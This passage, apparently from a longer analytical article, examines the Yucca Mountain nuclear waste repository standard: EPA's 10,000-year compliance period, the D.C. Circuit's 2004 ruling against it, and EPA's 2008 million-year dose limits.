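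The committee found "no scientific basis" for the 10,000-year limit in the sense that nothing in the physics or geology of the site picks out that date, not that a calculation behind it was wrong. Stopping there therefore requires some other kind of reason. A million-year cutoff does have a basis in the site, because scientists can't put bounds on what the rock and water will do after that. The committee's test would still miss a peak dose that came later, and DOE's 2008 projection left that possibility open because it showed the dose still rising in the final year.

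The committee acknowledged that choosing a time period also has "policy aspects that we have not addressed". It gave the example that EPA might want consistent policies for radioactive waste and other long-lived hazardous materials. In the preface to the National Research Council report, Fri wrote that the members could speak as experts only on science, and that no sharp line separates science from policy. The committee offered starting points on policy questions and accepted that EPA's final rule could differ markedly from them.

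EPA later relied on this concession, which does show that the committee did not think its advice settled everything. But the committee's only limit on its recommendation about peak risk was geologic stability, and saying that policy reasons might exist does not supply one. Because the Act tied EPA's standard to the committee's advice, the concession also became a legal question.

One member, Thomas Pigford, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley, attached a separate statement disagreeing about whom to assume would be exposed. The committee had described two approaches. One estimates the chance that people will be living and drilling wells where the contamination is, and the other assumes a subsistence farmer. The committee presented both as options because it considered the choice a matter of policy. Pigford argued that only the subsistence farmer approach was appropriate.

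According to Fri's preface, this was the only aspect of the compliance procedure on which Pigford's views diverged, so his statement does not dispute the advice to test at peak risk. The disagreement does affect how strict that test would be, because assuming that a farmer is using the water in every future gives a higher calculated risk than allowing for the chance that nobody is.

### EPA's reasons for keeping 10,000 years

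The Act required EPA to issue a standard within one year of receiving the advice, but EPA took almost six years. In 1999 it proposed a 10,000-year period and asked for comments on the committee's alternative. Nevada urged EPA to cover the time of peak dose. DOE replied that a much longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

In June 2001 EPA issued its final standard for Yucca Mountain and kept the 10,000 years. It acknowledged that the committee had recommended a test at peak risk, but concluded that this was not practical for regulatory decisions. The D.C. Circuit lists five considerations behind the choice:

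1. EPA uses 10,000 years in its programmes for other long-lived hazardous materials.
2. Part 191 uses 10,000 years to protect individuals from the same types of waste.
3. Many geological disposal programmes in other countries use 10,000 years.
4. No national or international radiation programme had ever regulated out to the time of peak dose, and a 10,000-year period puts more emphasis on things people can control, such as the repository's design.
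5. Projections of human exposure over very long periods are highly uncertain. EPA thought the committee might not have fully addressed changes in climate, their effect on the choice of RMEI, and the range of possible human behaviour.

#### Consistency with other standards

EPA's strongest argument was consistency with its treatment of hazardous chemicals, because the committee had named this as a policy EPA could pursue. The committee had not studied the question. In its National Academies Press chapter, it listed the comparison with toxic substances such as lead and cadmium among eight issues it had left aside, and noted that some of these substances last longer than many radioactive ones and can be more dangerous. It would be odd for a government to protect people from neptunium in the year 300,000 but not from cadmium.

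But a regulator could also remove the inconsistency by lengthening the period for chemicals. And the same period does not protect people equally from two wastes if one leaks later than the other, because a 10,000-year period covers most of the harm from a waste that leaks early but misses most of the harm from one that leaks late.

The appeal to Part 191 is weaker. The committee had compared its proposal with Part 191 and called the time period perhaps the most significant difference, so EPA was answering the committee with a rule the committee had already criticised. EPA could fairly say that people near two repositories holding the same kind of waste should have the same protection. But Part 191 had to work for sites in salt, basalt and tuff, while the new standard applied to one mountain, which scientists had studied for years and Congress had deliberately exempted from Part 191.

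EPA's original reason for choosing 10,000 years, to encourage DOE to pick sites with good natural barriers, also no longer applied. After 1987 DOE could legally study only one site. The First Circuit's approval gives the limit little support either, because the 10,000-year period it upheld applied to the cap on total releases. When the same court reviewed a time limit on individual doses, it wanted a reason that had to do with individuals.

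The committee knew about foreign practice when it gave its advice. It had hired Paul Dejonghe, formerly of Belgium's nuclear research centre, to summarise how other countries set their standards, and Charles McCombie of the Swiss waste disposal organisation was a member. Foreign use of 10,000 years is decent evidence that regulators can run a licensing process with that period, but it does little to show that the period suits Yucca Mountain, where DOE expected most waste packages to remain sealed for far longer.

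#### Precedent and things people can control

Lack of precedent is an awkward argument for EPA to make, because its own Federal Register notice described the 1985 standards as covering "a time frame without precedent in environmental regulations". If EPA had treated precedent as decisive then, it could not have adopted the 10,000-year limit.

The argument about control is stronger. DOE can change the thickness of a package but not the rock, so a test that concentrates on the packages directs effort to what engineers can improve. But in 1985 EPA defended 10,000 years as long enough to favour sites with good rock, and thought 1,000 years was enough to ensure good engineering. By 2001 it was defending 10,000 years partly because that period emphasised engineering.

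DOE's move from thin canisters to long-lived packages helps explain the shift, because a 10,000-year assessment that would once have tested the rock now mostly tested the packages.

A regulator can also refuse to license a repository if the rock will not hold the waste once the packages fail, but to judge this it needs a compliance period that extends past the failure. The committee wrote that it saw no technical basis for a period that was short compared with the time until peak risk or the time contamination takes to travel.

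DOE objected that a longer period would be unworkable. The calculations themselves seem to have been feasible, since DOE published million-year projections in 2002 and again in 2008. DOE may have been thinking of the licensing process, where it would have to defend every assumption behind a projection before the NRC, against opponents with their own experts. That is much harder than publishing the projection in an environmental impact statement. As the applicant, DOE also had an obvious interest in an easier test.

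#### Climate and human habits

EPA doubted that models could give "meaningful and reliable" projections over tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The committee had concluded that they could for most physical and geological processes. The committee's view deserves more weight on whether the science is good enough to support an assessment, because its members had the expertise to judge that. How reliable a projection must be before a regulator can base a licence on it is partly a policy question, and EPA had a legitimate role in answering it.

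In 1985 EPA doubted that assessments of individual dose could support a limit beyond 1,000 years. In 1992 it drafted a requirement for projections over 100,000 years, and in 2001 it doubted projections beyond 10,000 years. These positions are not strictly contradictory, because a projection may be reliable enough to publish but not to support an enforceable limit. Still, they suggest that EPA had no settled view of how far ahead modelling is reliable.

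The committee agreed with EPA that human habits are the hardest thing to predict, and put the limit of reasonable prediction at decades, or at most a few hundred years. But this undermines the case for a 10,000-year limit, because people's diets in the year 9,000 are as much guesswork as their diets in the year 90,000. If unpredictable habits were a reason to end the compliance period, it would have to end within a few centuries, before almost any package had failed.

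EPA had already told DOE to assume that society stays as it is today. That instruction works for any length of time because it replaces a prediction about society with an agreed assumption. The committee had proposed much the same approach.

EPA has a better argument based on climate. Over hundreds of thousands of years the region would pass through several colder and wetter periods, when people might live in other places, grow other crops and need less well water. The assumption that people's habits stay the same becomes more artificial as the climate departs from today's. EPA could have specified a different RMEI for wetter periods or accepted the present one as a deliberately simple test case. Either would have involved an arbitrary choice, but so did placing the RMEI in Amargosa Valley for the first 10,000 years.

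### Unreliable projections and unlimited doses

EPA's argument from uncertainty combines the claim that projections of doses in the far future are unreliable with the claim that those doses should face no limit. Someone who accepts that the projections are unreliable could still want a limit, and someone who trusts them could want none, for example because they think we owe less to people who live very far in the future, though EPA did not give that reason.

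EPA's argument that unreliable projections justify having no limit depends on the premise that a limit is only worth having if a regulator can check compliance with reasonable confidence. This premise is plausible. If the projected dose were close to random, relying on it might lead the NRC to reject a safe repository.

Rejecting a safe repository would also do harm. According to the D.C. Circuit, the country's nuclear waste was stored at more than 100 temporary sites in 39 states, and over 161 million people lived within 75 miles of one. The committee had not compared the risks of a repository with those of leaving the waste at the surface, so its report did not address this harm.

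However, a projection needs to be more reliable the closer it is to the limit. Suppose the true dose could be higher or lower than the projected dose by some factor. Whether the repository meets a limit of 15 mrem a year is then in doubt only if the projected dose is within that factor of the limit.

| Possible error in either direction | Clearly passes below | In doubt | Clearly fails above |
|---|---|---|---|
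| 3-fold | 5 mrem | 5 to 45 mrem | 45 mrem |
| 30-fold | 0.5 mrem | 0.5 to 450 mrem | 450 mrem |
| 1,000-fold | 0.015 mrem | 0.015 to 15,000 mrem | 15,000 mrem |

Even a projection that might be wrong by a factor of 30, which is poor by most standards, is accurate enough to accept a design with a projected dose of 0.1 mrem and reject one with a projected dose of 1,000 mrem. If the error could reach a factor of 1,000, almost every realistic projection could fall on either side of the limit, and few designs could be clearly accepted or rejected. EPA's conclusion therefore depends on how large the errors are, and showing only that they are large is not enough to support it.

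EPA considered the first 10,000 years predictable enough to regulate, yet DOE's highest projected dose for that period rose 12,000-fold between 2002 and 2008. Both projections met the 15 mrem limit because even the higher one was far below it. If a change that large did not make the limit useless in the early period, uncertainty alone can't show that a limit would be useless later.

The 2001 rule set no dose limit after 10,000 years, so a repository with a projected dose of 10,000 mrem a year in the year 300,000 would have passed as easily as one with 1 mrem. By EPA's estimate of cancer risk, each year of exposure at the higher dose carries about a 1 in 170 chance of a fatal cancer. DOE had to publish the projected dose, so Congress or the public could have objected to it, but the NRC could not have refused a licence for exceeding a dose limit in that period.

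EPA could have regulated the later period in several ways while admitting that it was harder to predict. It could have set a higher limit for that period, so that only a very bad projection would fail. It could have asked for weaker proof, as it had in 1985, when 10,000 years itself seemed extraordinarily long. Or it could have written more of the untestable assumptions into the rule, as it had for people's diets and the location of their wells.

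## Why the court rejected the 10,000-year period in 2004

The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had told EPA to base its standard on the National Academies' advice, and EPA adopted a period that the Academies' committee had advised against. The judges had to decide how far an agency may depart from advice that the law requires it to use. They did not decide how long a compliance period should be or whether EPA's rule would keep people safe.

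### Who sued, and over what

Nevada sued on 27 June 2001, two weeks after EPA published its rule, according to *The Court's Ruling*, a web page on the state's lawsuits. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and six other environmental groups also sued, according to NRDC's *Environmentalists, Nevada Prevail on Key Issue of Yucca Court Case* (2004). All of them wanted a stricter rule.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the nuclear industry's trade association, also sued, but to remove EPA's separate limits on groundwater contamination, which it considered unnecessary. The case bears NEI's name, but Nevada brought the successful challenge.

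Nevada, Clark County and the city of Las Vegas also challenged NRC's licensing rule, the decisions of DOE and President Bush to recommend the site, and Congress's 2002 resolution approving it. The D.C. Circuit combined 13 petitions and heard them on 14 January 2004. Judges Harry Edwards, Karen Henderson and David Tatel ruled unanimously on 9 July, and Tatel wrote the part on EPA's rule.

### How a living resident could sue over distant harm

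A federal court will only hear a case from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury, present or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. This requirement is an obstacle to challenging a repository standard, because most of the people the standard might fail to protect will not be born for thousands of years.

To establish standing, the environmental groups relied on Ed Goedhart, a member of two of them, who lived and worked in Amargosa Valley, 18 miles from Yucca Mountain. He stated that EPA's weak standards would allow radioactive material to contaminate his community's groundwater. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the contamination might take thousands of years to arrive, but held that Goedhart already had an injury because he lived next to land where the government planned to bury the waste. It had taken a similar view in 1999 of people living near a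 landfill that might receive hazardous waste. Since one petitioner with standing was enough, the court did not decide whether Nevada had it too.

The court treated the injury as a present one, so it avoided asking who may sue on behalf of people in the year 300,000. But the injury does not match the complaint very well. Goedhart would be dead long before the year 10,000, and he would live beside the same site whatever the compliance period was. The judges thought a stricter rule would probably remedy his harm, but did not explain how. A stricter rule might lead DOE to build a safer repository or prevent it from building one at all, and either would change what the government put near his home.

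### The two-step test

To decide whether EPA's standard was "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings and recommendations, as the 1992 Act required, the judges applied a test that the Supreme Court had laid down in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) for reviewing how an agency reads a law that it administers:

1. If Congress has clearly answered the exact question, the agency and the court must both follow that answer.
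2. If the law is silent or ambiguous, the court must accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the law differently.

At the first step, the judges sided with EPA, concluding that Congress had not dictated exactly how the agency must use the Academy's advice. The D.C. Circuit had already interpreted both halves of the phrase in air pollution cases. It had found "based on" ambiguous, because an agency may also use other material if it does not abandon or replace what it must rely on. It had also held that "consistent with" requires compatibility, not an exact match. House and Senate negotiators had also written in their report on the 1992 Act that they did not intend the Academy to set the standard and that EPA would keep its discretion.

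When EPA published the rule, it wrote that it had treated the Academy's report as a starting point and did not have to adopt the recommendations mechanically. The judges agreed that EPA could depart from the advice to some extent, so the outcome depended on whether a 10,000-year period departed too far from it.

### Why EPA's reading was unreasonable

At the second step, the judges found that EPA's 10,000-year period could not reasonably count as "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice. EPA knew it was departing from the committee's recommendation and introduced its own conclusion with the words "Despite NAS's recommendation". *The Court's Ruling* reports that Judge Tatel asked at the hearing what could be more inconsistent with the Academy's advice.

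The judges compared the case to one the same court had decided in 2000, about a law that required fishing quotas to be "consistent with" a management plan. The court had found that phrase ambiguous too, but still struck down a quota that had only an 18 per cent chance of meeting its conservation target. An ambiguous phrase can have several acceptable meanings and still rule some things out. People may disagree about how likely a quota must be to succeed, but no sensible reading allows one that is four times as likely to fail as to succeed. The judges wrote that to uphold the 10,000-year period, they would have had to read "based upon" as "in disregard of".

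EPA's position was in one way harder to defend than the fishery agency's. The fishery agency's quota was a poor means of reaching a target, whereas EPA had openly declined to adopt the target that the Academy recommended. EPA had explained its decision, but the Act did not allow it to set the recommendation aside merely by giving reasons.

### EPA's defences and the court's answers

EPA argued that Congress had wanted a 10,000-year period, because Congress had used that period in its question to the Academy about human intrusion and had named no other after the First Circuit upheld it in the general standard. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy's advice in setting any compliance period, so Congress's failure to name one did not amount to approval of the old one. The judges could also have noted that Congress exempted Yucca Mountain from the general standard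 at about the same time, which suggests that it was not endorsing that standard's time limit.

EPA also relied on the committee's remark that choosing a time period has policy aspects the committee had not addressed. The judges called this "far too thin a reed". In their view, a general remark about policy could not turn a recommendation to test at peak risk into permission to choose whatever period best suited EPA's goals. They added that the court, not the Academy, must decide whether EPA had complied with the Act.

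The judges may have dismissed the committee's remark about policy reasons too quickly. EPA had relied on the committee's own example of such a reason, consistency with the rules for other hazardous materials, and the remark could be read as allowing EPA to balance the recommendation against consistency. But a balance would normally preserve part of the recommendation, and EPA had set no dose limit for the time of peak risk.

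EPA also defended the 10,000-year period by saying that it was based on the committee's finding that nobody can predict human activity more than a few hundred years ahead. The judges replied that the committee had taken the same uncertainty into account and still advised against stopping at 10,000 years. The Act did not allow EPA to accept the committee's evidence but draw a different conclusion from it, because Congress had tied the standard to the Academy's recommendations as well as its findings.

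#### A calculation with no limit attached

The rule required DOE to calculate and publish the peak dose, even if it occurred after 10,000 years. EPA's most important defence at the hearing was its lawyer's argument that this requirement made the rule consistent with the Academy's advice.

The National Academy of Sciences (NAS) committee had recommended a compliance test at the time of peak risk, but EPA required only a projection for that time. The rule stated that "No regulatory standard" applied to the result, so no result could disqualify the repository. The D.C. Circuit said the requirement might have been, at most, "a nod to NAS".

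The calculated peak dose could have had little effect on a licence, as Nevada's dispute with NRC shows. When NRC published its licensing rule, it stated that it did not have to make any finding about the peak dose and that nobody could contest the calculation at a licensing hearing. Nevada challenged this, and NRC conceded in its written argument to the court that opponents could contest the calculation if they had substantial new information against it.

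This concession would have let Nevada challenge DOE's calculation of the peak dose, but it would not have protected anyone if that dose was very high and DOE had calculated it correctly.

### What the court decided and what it left open

The court rejected nearly all of Nevada's other challenges but vacated EPA's rule only "to the extent that it incorporates" a 10,000-year compliance period. It also vacated the identical period in NRC's rule, because the Act required NRC's rule to match EPA's.

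| Challenge | Who brought it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's 10,000-year period | Nevada and environmental groups | Nevada won |
| NRC's 10,000-year period | Nevada, Clark County and Las Vegas | Nevada won, because NRC's period had to match EPA's |
| The RMEI's location 18 kilometres away | Nevada and environmental groups | EPA won |
| EPA's separate groundwater limits | NEI | EPA won |
| NRC's refusal to require that rock be the main barrier | Nevada, Clark County and Las Vegas | NRC won |
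| The resolution approving the site | Nevada, Clark County and Las Vegas | The federal government won |
| DOE's and the president's recommendation of the site | Nevada, Clark County and Las Vegas | Moot, because Congress had since approved the site by law |

The judges quoted the committee's warning that a 10,000-year period might be inconsistent with protecting public health, but they did not themselves find that the period was unsafe or make any finding about doses or cancers.

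The judges also did not decide whether the period was arbitrary, as Nevada had claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that lack a rational basis. They did not need to consider that claim because they had already rejected the period under the Energy Policy Act. *The Court's Ruling* therefore wrongly reports that they found the period arbitrary.

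#### Whether EPA could have won without the Academy clause

EPA might well have won on arbitrariness, judging by how the D.C. Circuit handled Nevada's complaint about the RMEI's location. Nevada argued that people could settle much closer to the mountain than 18 kilometres and receive larger doses. EPA answered that the water table is deeper near the mountain, and that irrigating crops is uneconomic where the water is more than 300 feet down, so people living closer would drink contaminated water but would be unlikely to grow food with it. DOE had projected a lower peak dose for someone 5 kilometres away who only drank the water than for someone 20 kilometres away who also ate local food.

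This reasoning assumes that today's economic conditions will last indefinitely. The judges called that assumption "odd", but Nevada had not challenged it. The court upheld the location, explaining that courts owe an agency great deference when it has to draw a line in a complicated technical matter.

EPA had given five reasons for setting the compliance period at 10,000 years. The court might have accepted them if Congress had not required EPA's standard to be consistent with the National Academy of Sciences' recommendations, although the First Circuit had found EPA's explanation for its earlier 1,000-year limit inadequate. Nevada's victory depended on that unusual clause in one Act, and someone challenging a different time limit might have no similar clause to rely on.

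The judges did not rule on NRC's reasons for the period either. NRC had argued that the waste is inherently most hazardous in the first 10,000 years. That is true, but DOE expected almost none of the waste to reach people in that time, so the argument is a better reason for strong packages than for ending the compliance test at 10,000 years. NRC had also argued that humans would almost certainly evolve over periods approaching a million years, making it nearly impossible to make useful assumptions about their exposure.

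#### Why the groundwater limits survived

NEI used the same phrase in the Act to challenge the groundwater limits. It argued that EPA had acted inconsistently with the Academy's recommendations by adding separate groundwater limits, which the Academy had not recommended. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the Academy's committee had not advised against such limits. The committee had written that it made no recommendation for them because its advice concerned risks to individuals.

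NEI then produced a 1999 letter in which officials of the Academy's waste management board sharply criticised the groundwater limits. The judges held that the Act referred only to the Academy's formal study, not to later letters. EPA could therefore make policy on matters the study had not addressed, but it could not adopt a compliance period the study had rejected.

The groundwater limits also applied for 10,000 years. The judges didn't discuss separately whether the Academy's advice required EPA to change that period too.

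#### How much EPA could adjust

The court said EPA could either write a new standard that was based upon and consistent with the Academy's advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from that advice. The judges added that this "might be a very different case" if EPA had started with peak dose and then adjusted for policy considerations that the Academy had not weighed.

The judges did not say how large an adjustment could be. The opinion does not settle whether EPA could have set a less strict limit at the time of peak dose or ended the compliance period at 100,000 years. It does suggest that starting from peak dose would not have been enough by itself, because the judges objected both to how EPA had treated the committee's advice and to the 10,000-year period, which the committee had rejected. If EPA had started at a million years and then argued for reducing the period to 10,000, it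 would have answered only the first objection.

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges hearing such a case now would decide for themselves what "based upon and consistent with" means, rather than accept any permissible reading from EPA. EPA lost under the more lenient test and would probably lose again, although courts must still respect any discretion that Congress gave an agency.

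### Reactions to the ruling

Physics Today's *Court Rules Against 10 000-Year Radiation Safety Standard at Yucca Mountain* (2004) reports that all sides declared victory within hours of the ruling. Nevada's attorney general, Brian Sandoval, said the project was "stopped in its tracks" because the court had recognised that it was not based on sound science. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Statement on U.S. Court of Appeals Decision Regarding Yucca Mountain* (2004), Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said he was pleased that the court had dismissed all challenges to the choice of site, and called the project's scientific basis sound.

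The judges did not assess the science, so the ruling supports neither man's claim about it. Abraham correctly noted that the court had not questioned the scientific validity of EPA's standards, but the judges vacated the 10,000-year period because EPA had rejected the advice of the scientists Congress had told it to consult.

NEI's executive vice president, Angie Howard, said the decision on the 10,000-year period should not impede work at the repository, according to the construction magazine ENR. Senator Pete Domenici, one of the project's main supporters, told Physics Today that the ruling might end the nuclear industry if it stood. Two weeks later, Parker warned in the Las Vegas Weekly that few of the Nevadans celebrating had read the fine print.

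The court delayed its order until any appeals were over, which let DOE keep working on its licence application. The federal government decided not to ask for a rehearing, but NEI did. The Las Vegas Sun (2004) reported NEI's argument that EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and then taken other factors into account. NEI was trying to fit the rule into the "very different case" that the judges had described. EPA had called the Academy's report a starting point, but it had not kept any limit at the time of peak dose. The court refused the request in one sentence on 1 September, and the ruling took effect a week later.

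In November NEI decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2004), so the ruling stood. Unless Congress changed the law to restore the 10,000-year period, EPA would have to write a new standard. A congressional staff member told Physics Today that changing the law would not be an easy vote. 2004 was also an election year, and Nevada was a swing state.

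## The million-year standard of 2008

EPA responded to the court by adding a second dose limit. The 15 mrem limit still covers the first 10,000 years, and a looser one applies from then until a million years after the repository closes. EPA proposed the change in August 2005. The final rule, issued in October 2008, lowered the proposed limit for the later period and changed the statistic that DOE must compare with it.

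Some commenters had urged EPA to defend the 10,000-year period again. They took the judges' remark about a "very different case" to mean that EPA could keep it by giving a better explanation. EPA declined because it could not see how to reconcile its earlier reasons with the Academies' advice. It accepted the Academies' advice on the length of the period and addressed its concerns about distant projections through the dose limit and the modelling rules.

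### From 350 mrem to 100 mrem

| Time after closure | 2005 proposal | 2008 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 mrem/yr, judged by the mean | 15 mrem/yr, judged by the mean |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | 350 mrem/yr, judged by the median | 100 mrem/yr, judged by the mean |
| After 1 million years | No limit | No limit |

EPA's proposed limit of 350 mrem was its estimate of how much more natural radiation people receive in Colorado than in Amargosa Valley. Under that limit, somebody living near the repository would receive no more radiation from natural sources and the waste combined than a Coloradan receives from natural sources today.

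Although the comparison shows that people already live with doses of this size, it does not show that an operator may add that much to somebody else's dose. Many commenters objected to using natural radiation to judge how much a man-made facility may release. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research pointed out in a press release, *EPA Proposed Rule on Repository for High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2005), that 350 mrem was three and a half times the limit on the public's dose from all human activities other than medicine.

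The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, calculated that a lifetime of exposure to 350 mrem a year would give cancer to 1 person in 36, and that about half of those cancers would be fatal. EPA's risk figure, a 5.75 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer per rem, gives nearly the same result. At 350 mrem a year, a person would receive 24.5 rem over 70 years, which corresponds to about a 1 in 71 chance of fatal cancer.

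The difference in natural radiation dose between Colorado and Amargosa Valley was also hard to calculate. Most of that dose comes from radon inside houses, and commenters told EPA that about 90 per cent of Amargosa Valley's residents live in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe. Experts also use different factors to convert radon levels into doses. EPA concluded that there was no agreed way to calculate the difference and abandoned the method.

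### Why the mean and the median can disagree

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 runs of a performance assessment give these doses for the year 400,000:

- 180 runs give 10 mrem.
- 90 runs give 100 mrem.
- 30 runs give 2,000 mrem.

The median, or middle value, is 10 mrem. The mean is (180 × 10 + 90 × 100 + 30 × 2,000) ÷ 300, or 236 mrem. The repository would meet a limit of 100 mrem if judged by the median, but not if judged by the mean.

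If the 30 worst runs gave 20,000 mrem instead of 2,000, the mean would rise to 2,036 mrem, but the median would still be 10, so the repository would have passed the test that EPA proposed in 2005. Nearly half the runs could have given any dose, however high, without changing the result.

EPA had wanted a statistic that extreme results would not affect. It thought that modellers might respond to uncertainty by adding pessimistic assumptions, and that a few very high doses would then pull the mean away from most of the results. Nevada answered, in comments reprinted in EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008), that DOE should fix its model if it was too pessimistic. That is a good answer when an assumption is wrong, but when one is merely unlikely, the high dose is information about the risk, and the median discards it.

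NIRS objected that under a median limit, half of all doses would exceed 350 mrem and many people would receive them. This misreads the proposal, which applied the limit to the median of the model's results for one hypothetical person. But the proposal would have allowed half of those results to exceed 350 mrem by any amount.

The National Academies' committee had recommended the mean. EPA had already lost one court case for departing from the committee's advice, and in the final rule it adopted the mean for the whole million years. In DOE's projection for the first 10,000 years, the mean was about twice the median. If later doses were distributed similarly, the lower dose limit and the switch from the median to the mean would together make the final standard about seven times as strict as the proposed one.

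### Why EPA allowed a higher dose later

The committee had not recommended a dose limit, because it thought science could not settle how much risk is acceptable. It had written that one limit could apply to every generation, but left that choice to "social judgment". EPA took this as permission to set two limits and argued that both were fair to future generations.

For the later limit, EPA borrowed the international public dose limit of 100 mrem a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose advice most governments follow, recommended this figure in 1990 and again in 2007. ICRP considered both the harm from radiation and how natural doses vary. Excluding radon, people receive about 100 mrem a year from nature, and at least twice that in some high places. Adopters of the limit include the European Union, Canada and Japan. EPA reasoned that a dose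 considered safe enough for people today would also protect people hundreds of thousands of years from now.

The 100 mrem limit allows a higher risk than EPA normally accepts. EPA began with a range of yearly fatal cancer risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The risk at 15 mrem falls within that range, but the risk at 100 mrem is nearly six times the upper end. EPA said that its usual policy suited cases where people can check a projection by measurement or keep control of a site, and that neither is possible over a million years.

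EPA also relied on Robert Fri's warning to the Senate about excessive conservatism. Fri, speaking for himself and not for the committee, saw a higher limit as a way to offset the assumption that somebody always lives where the water is most contaminated. He gave no opinion on how high the limit should be.

As a rough calculation, suppose the water would give its user 100 mrem a year, but there is only a 15 per cent chance that anyone is there to use it. The average dose across all possible futures is then 15 mrem. A limit of 100 mrem for someone who is always present is therefore about as strict as a limit of 15 mrem for someone who is present 15 per cent of the time. For the proposed limit of 350 mrem, the equivalent chance is about 4 per cent. EPA did not derive either limit this way, and nobody knows the true chance, so Fri's argument supports some increase but no particular number.

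### How EPA measured the growth in uncertainty

EPA's main reason for the looser limit was that dose projections become less certain with time. Commenters had challenged this claim, so EPA tested it with a simplified model of the site:

1. It used DOE's ranges of values for the rock and groundwater, but removed the drip shields and some other engineered barriers.
2. It calculated how many waste packages would have to fail for the mean dose to be exactly 15 mrem a year at 10,000 years, the most that the rule allows.
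3. It kept the number of failed packages fixed and followed the waste from them until the dose peaked.
4. It compared the spread of doses, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, at 10,000 years and at the peak.

The spread grew about a hundredfold. Because no more packages failed after 10,000 years, the growth came only from uncertainty about how the waste dissolves and moves through the rock and water.

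The hundredfold figure probably overstates how much less reliable the projections become. EPA describes the spread as the difference between the two percentiles, and the doses also grew, from a mean of 15 mrem to peaks of several hundred. If the peak was 300 mrem, the doses grew twentyfold, and the difference would have grown twentyfold even if the projections had stayed as accurate in percentage terms. Only the remaining fivefold growth would represent a loss of accuracy.

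The calculation also leaves out the failure of further packages, which EPA considered the largest source of uncertainty. David Kocher, one of the commenters, thought uncertainty would be greatest while the packages were failing and would shrink once they had all failed, even if doses were still rising. EPA accepted that some uncertainty would disappear at that point, but replied that the packages might take hundreds of thousands of years to fail and that the rock would change gradually during that time.

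Kocher also questioned EPA's use of international reports, which generally hold that uncertainty grows with time. Those reports assume that nobody knows how people will live in the distant future. EPA had removed most of that uncertainty at Yucca Mountain by telling DOE to assume that people live as they do today, so the reports support EPA's argument less than the agency suggested.

EPA's modelling also suggested that a performance assessment can't reliably distinguish between versions of the repository whose peak doses differ by tens of mrem a year. EPA compared this to finding two neighbouring buildings on a map that shows only the main roads. This is a fair reason to doubt a finding that a projected dose of 30 mrem fails a 15 mrem limit. But raising the limit to 100 mrem doesn't remove the problem, because the same model couldn't reliably distinguish 90 mrem from 120. The problem matters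 only for designs with projected doses near the limit, and DOE's highest median dose, about 1 mrem, was far below both limits.

In this model, a repository that just met the 15 mrem limit at 10,000 years later exposed people to a peak dose of several hundred mrem a year, even though no more packages failed. EPA used this result to argue that a limit of 100 mrem at the peak is not really looser than one of 15 mrem at 10,000 years. The argument is reasonable, but it also counts against the 2001 rule, under which the hypothetical repository would have passed.

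EPA thought it might be impossible for a repository to exceed 15 mrem in the first 10,000 years without exceeding 100 mrem later. In that case, any repository that met the later limit would also meet the earlier one. EPA kept the earlier limit partly in case packages failed sooner than expected, and partly to make clear that Yucca Mountain would offer at least as much protection as the government's existing repository for weapons waste in New Mexico.

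### Objections to the looser limit

Nevada argued that uncertainty is a reason for more caution. It wrote that no reasonable regulator would hold a bridge to a weaker safety standard because engineers could predict its performance only over the short term. It also listed about a dozen cases, including rules on pesticides, drinking water and locomotive emissions, in which EPA had responded to uncertainty with cautious assumptions.

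EPA replied that people maintain bridges, whereas a repository has to work without human help. Nobody would expect a bridge to perform as well after even a few decades without maintenance. EPA also said that in Nevada's other examples, officials can monitor the results and correct their mistakes.

This explains why a repository's performance will decline, but not why the people living near it should face a higher permitted dose. If nobody will be able to correct a mistake, that seems to be a reason for a larger safety margin.

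EPA had a better argument against combining too many safety margins. A regulator can require cautious assumptions about corrosion and still choose a moderate dose limit. If it requires very cautious assumptions and a very low limit, it may reject a repository that would be safer than leaving the waste where it is. Thomas Bjerstedt, a commenter who supported the 2005 proposal, made the related argument that no model can really show that a repository will keep doses to a few tens of millirem for a million years, and that a limit that low would therefore doom the project whatever its merits.

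#### One source and the whole public limit

The ICRP's 100 mrem limit is meant to cover all man-made sources together, and the 15 mrem limit was only a share of it. After 10,000 years, the standard allows Yucca Mountain alone to contribute the full 100 mrem.

EPA answered that the other sources near the mountain are negligible today, and that its rules require DOE to assume present conditions will continue. It added that NRC's general regulations also allow a single licensed operation to expose a member of the public to up to 100 mrem a year, though some types of facility must meet lower limits.

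The first answer holds only if nobody builds another source of radiation in the area for a million years. EPA could say any other assumption would be speculation, but regulators divide up the total because they do not know what will be built later, and they know far less about the year 300,000 than about the next few decades.

#### The groundwater limits

EPA did not extend its separate limits on groundwater contamination, which still end at 10,000 years. Until then, substances that emit beta and gamma radiation, including technetium-99 and iodine-129, may give no more than 4 mrem a year to someone who drinks two litres of the water a day. Afterwards, the only limit is 100 mrem a year from all exposure routes combined.

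EPA's legal case for this is fairly strong, because the court based its ruling on the committee's advice, which did not cover groundwater limits. EPA therefore told the public that it would not consider comments on the subject, although many people sent them.

The practical case is weaker because the groundwater limits, like the old dose limit, apply to the period when they are least likely to be needed.

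### A million years is also a cutoff

The committee had said the site's geology would remain stable for a time "on the order of" a million years. The 2008 rule defines the period of geologic stability as ending at exactly one million years. Some commenters thought the committee's phrase could mean as long as ten million years and wanted EPA to allow a longer test if the geology justified it.

EPA replied that nobody can know how long the site will stay stable, and that DOE and NRC needed a definite end point. The time of the peak depends mostly on how fast the packages fail, which depends on many uncertain quantities. If the period were loosely defined, the parties to a licensing hearing could argue indefinitely about whether the peak fell inside it. A fixed date avoids that dispute, because DOE has to meet the limit in every year up to that date, whenever the peak comes.

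This is a good reason to fix a date, but it would support 10,000 years just as well as a million. To justify a million, EPA turned to the site:

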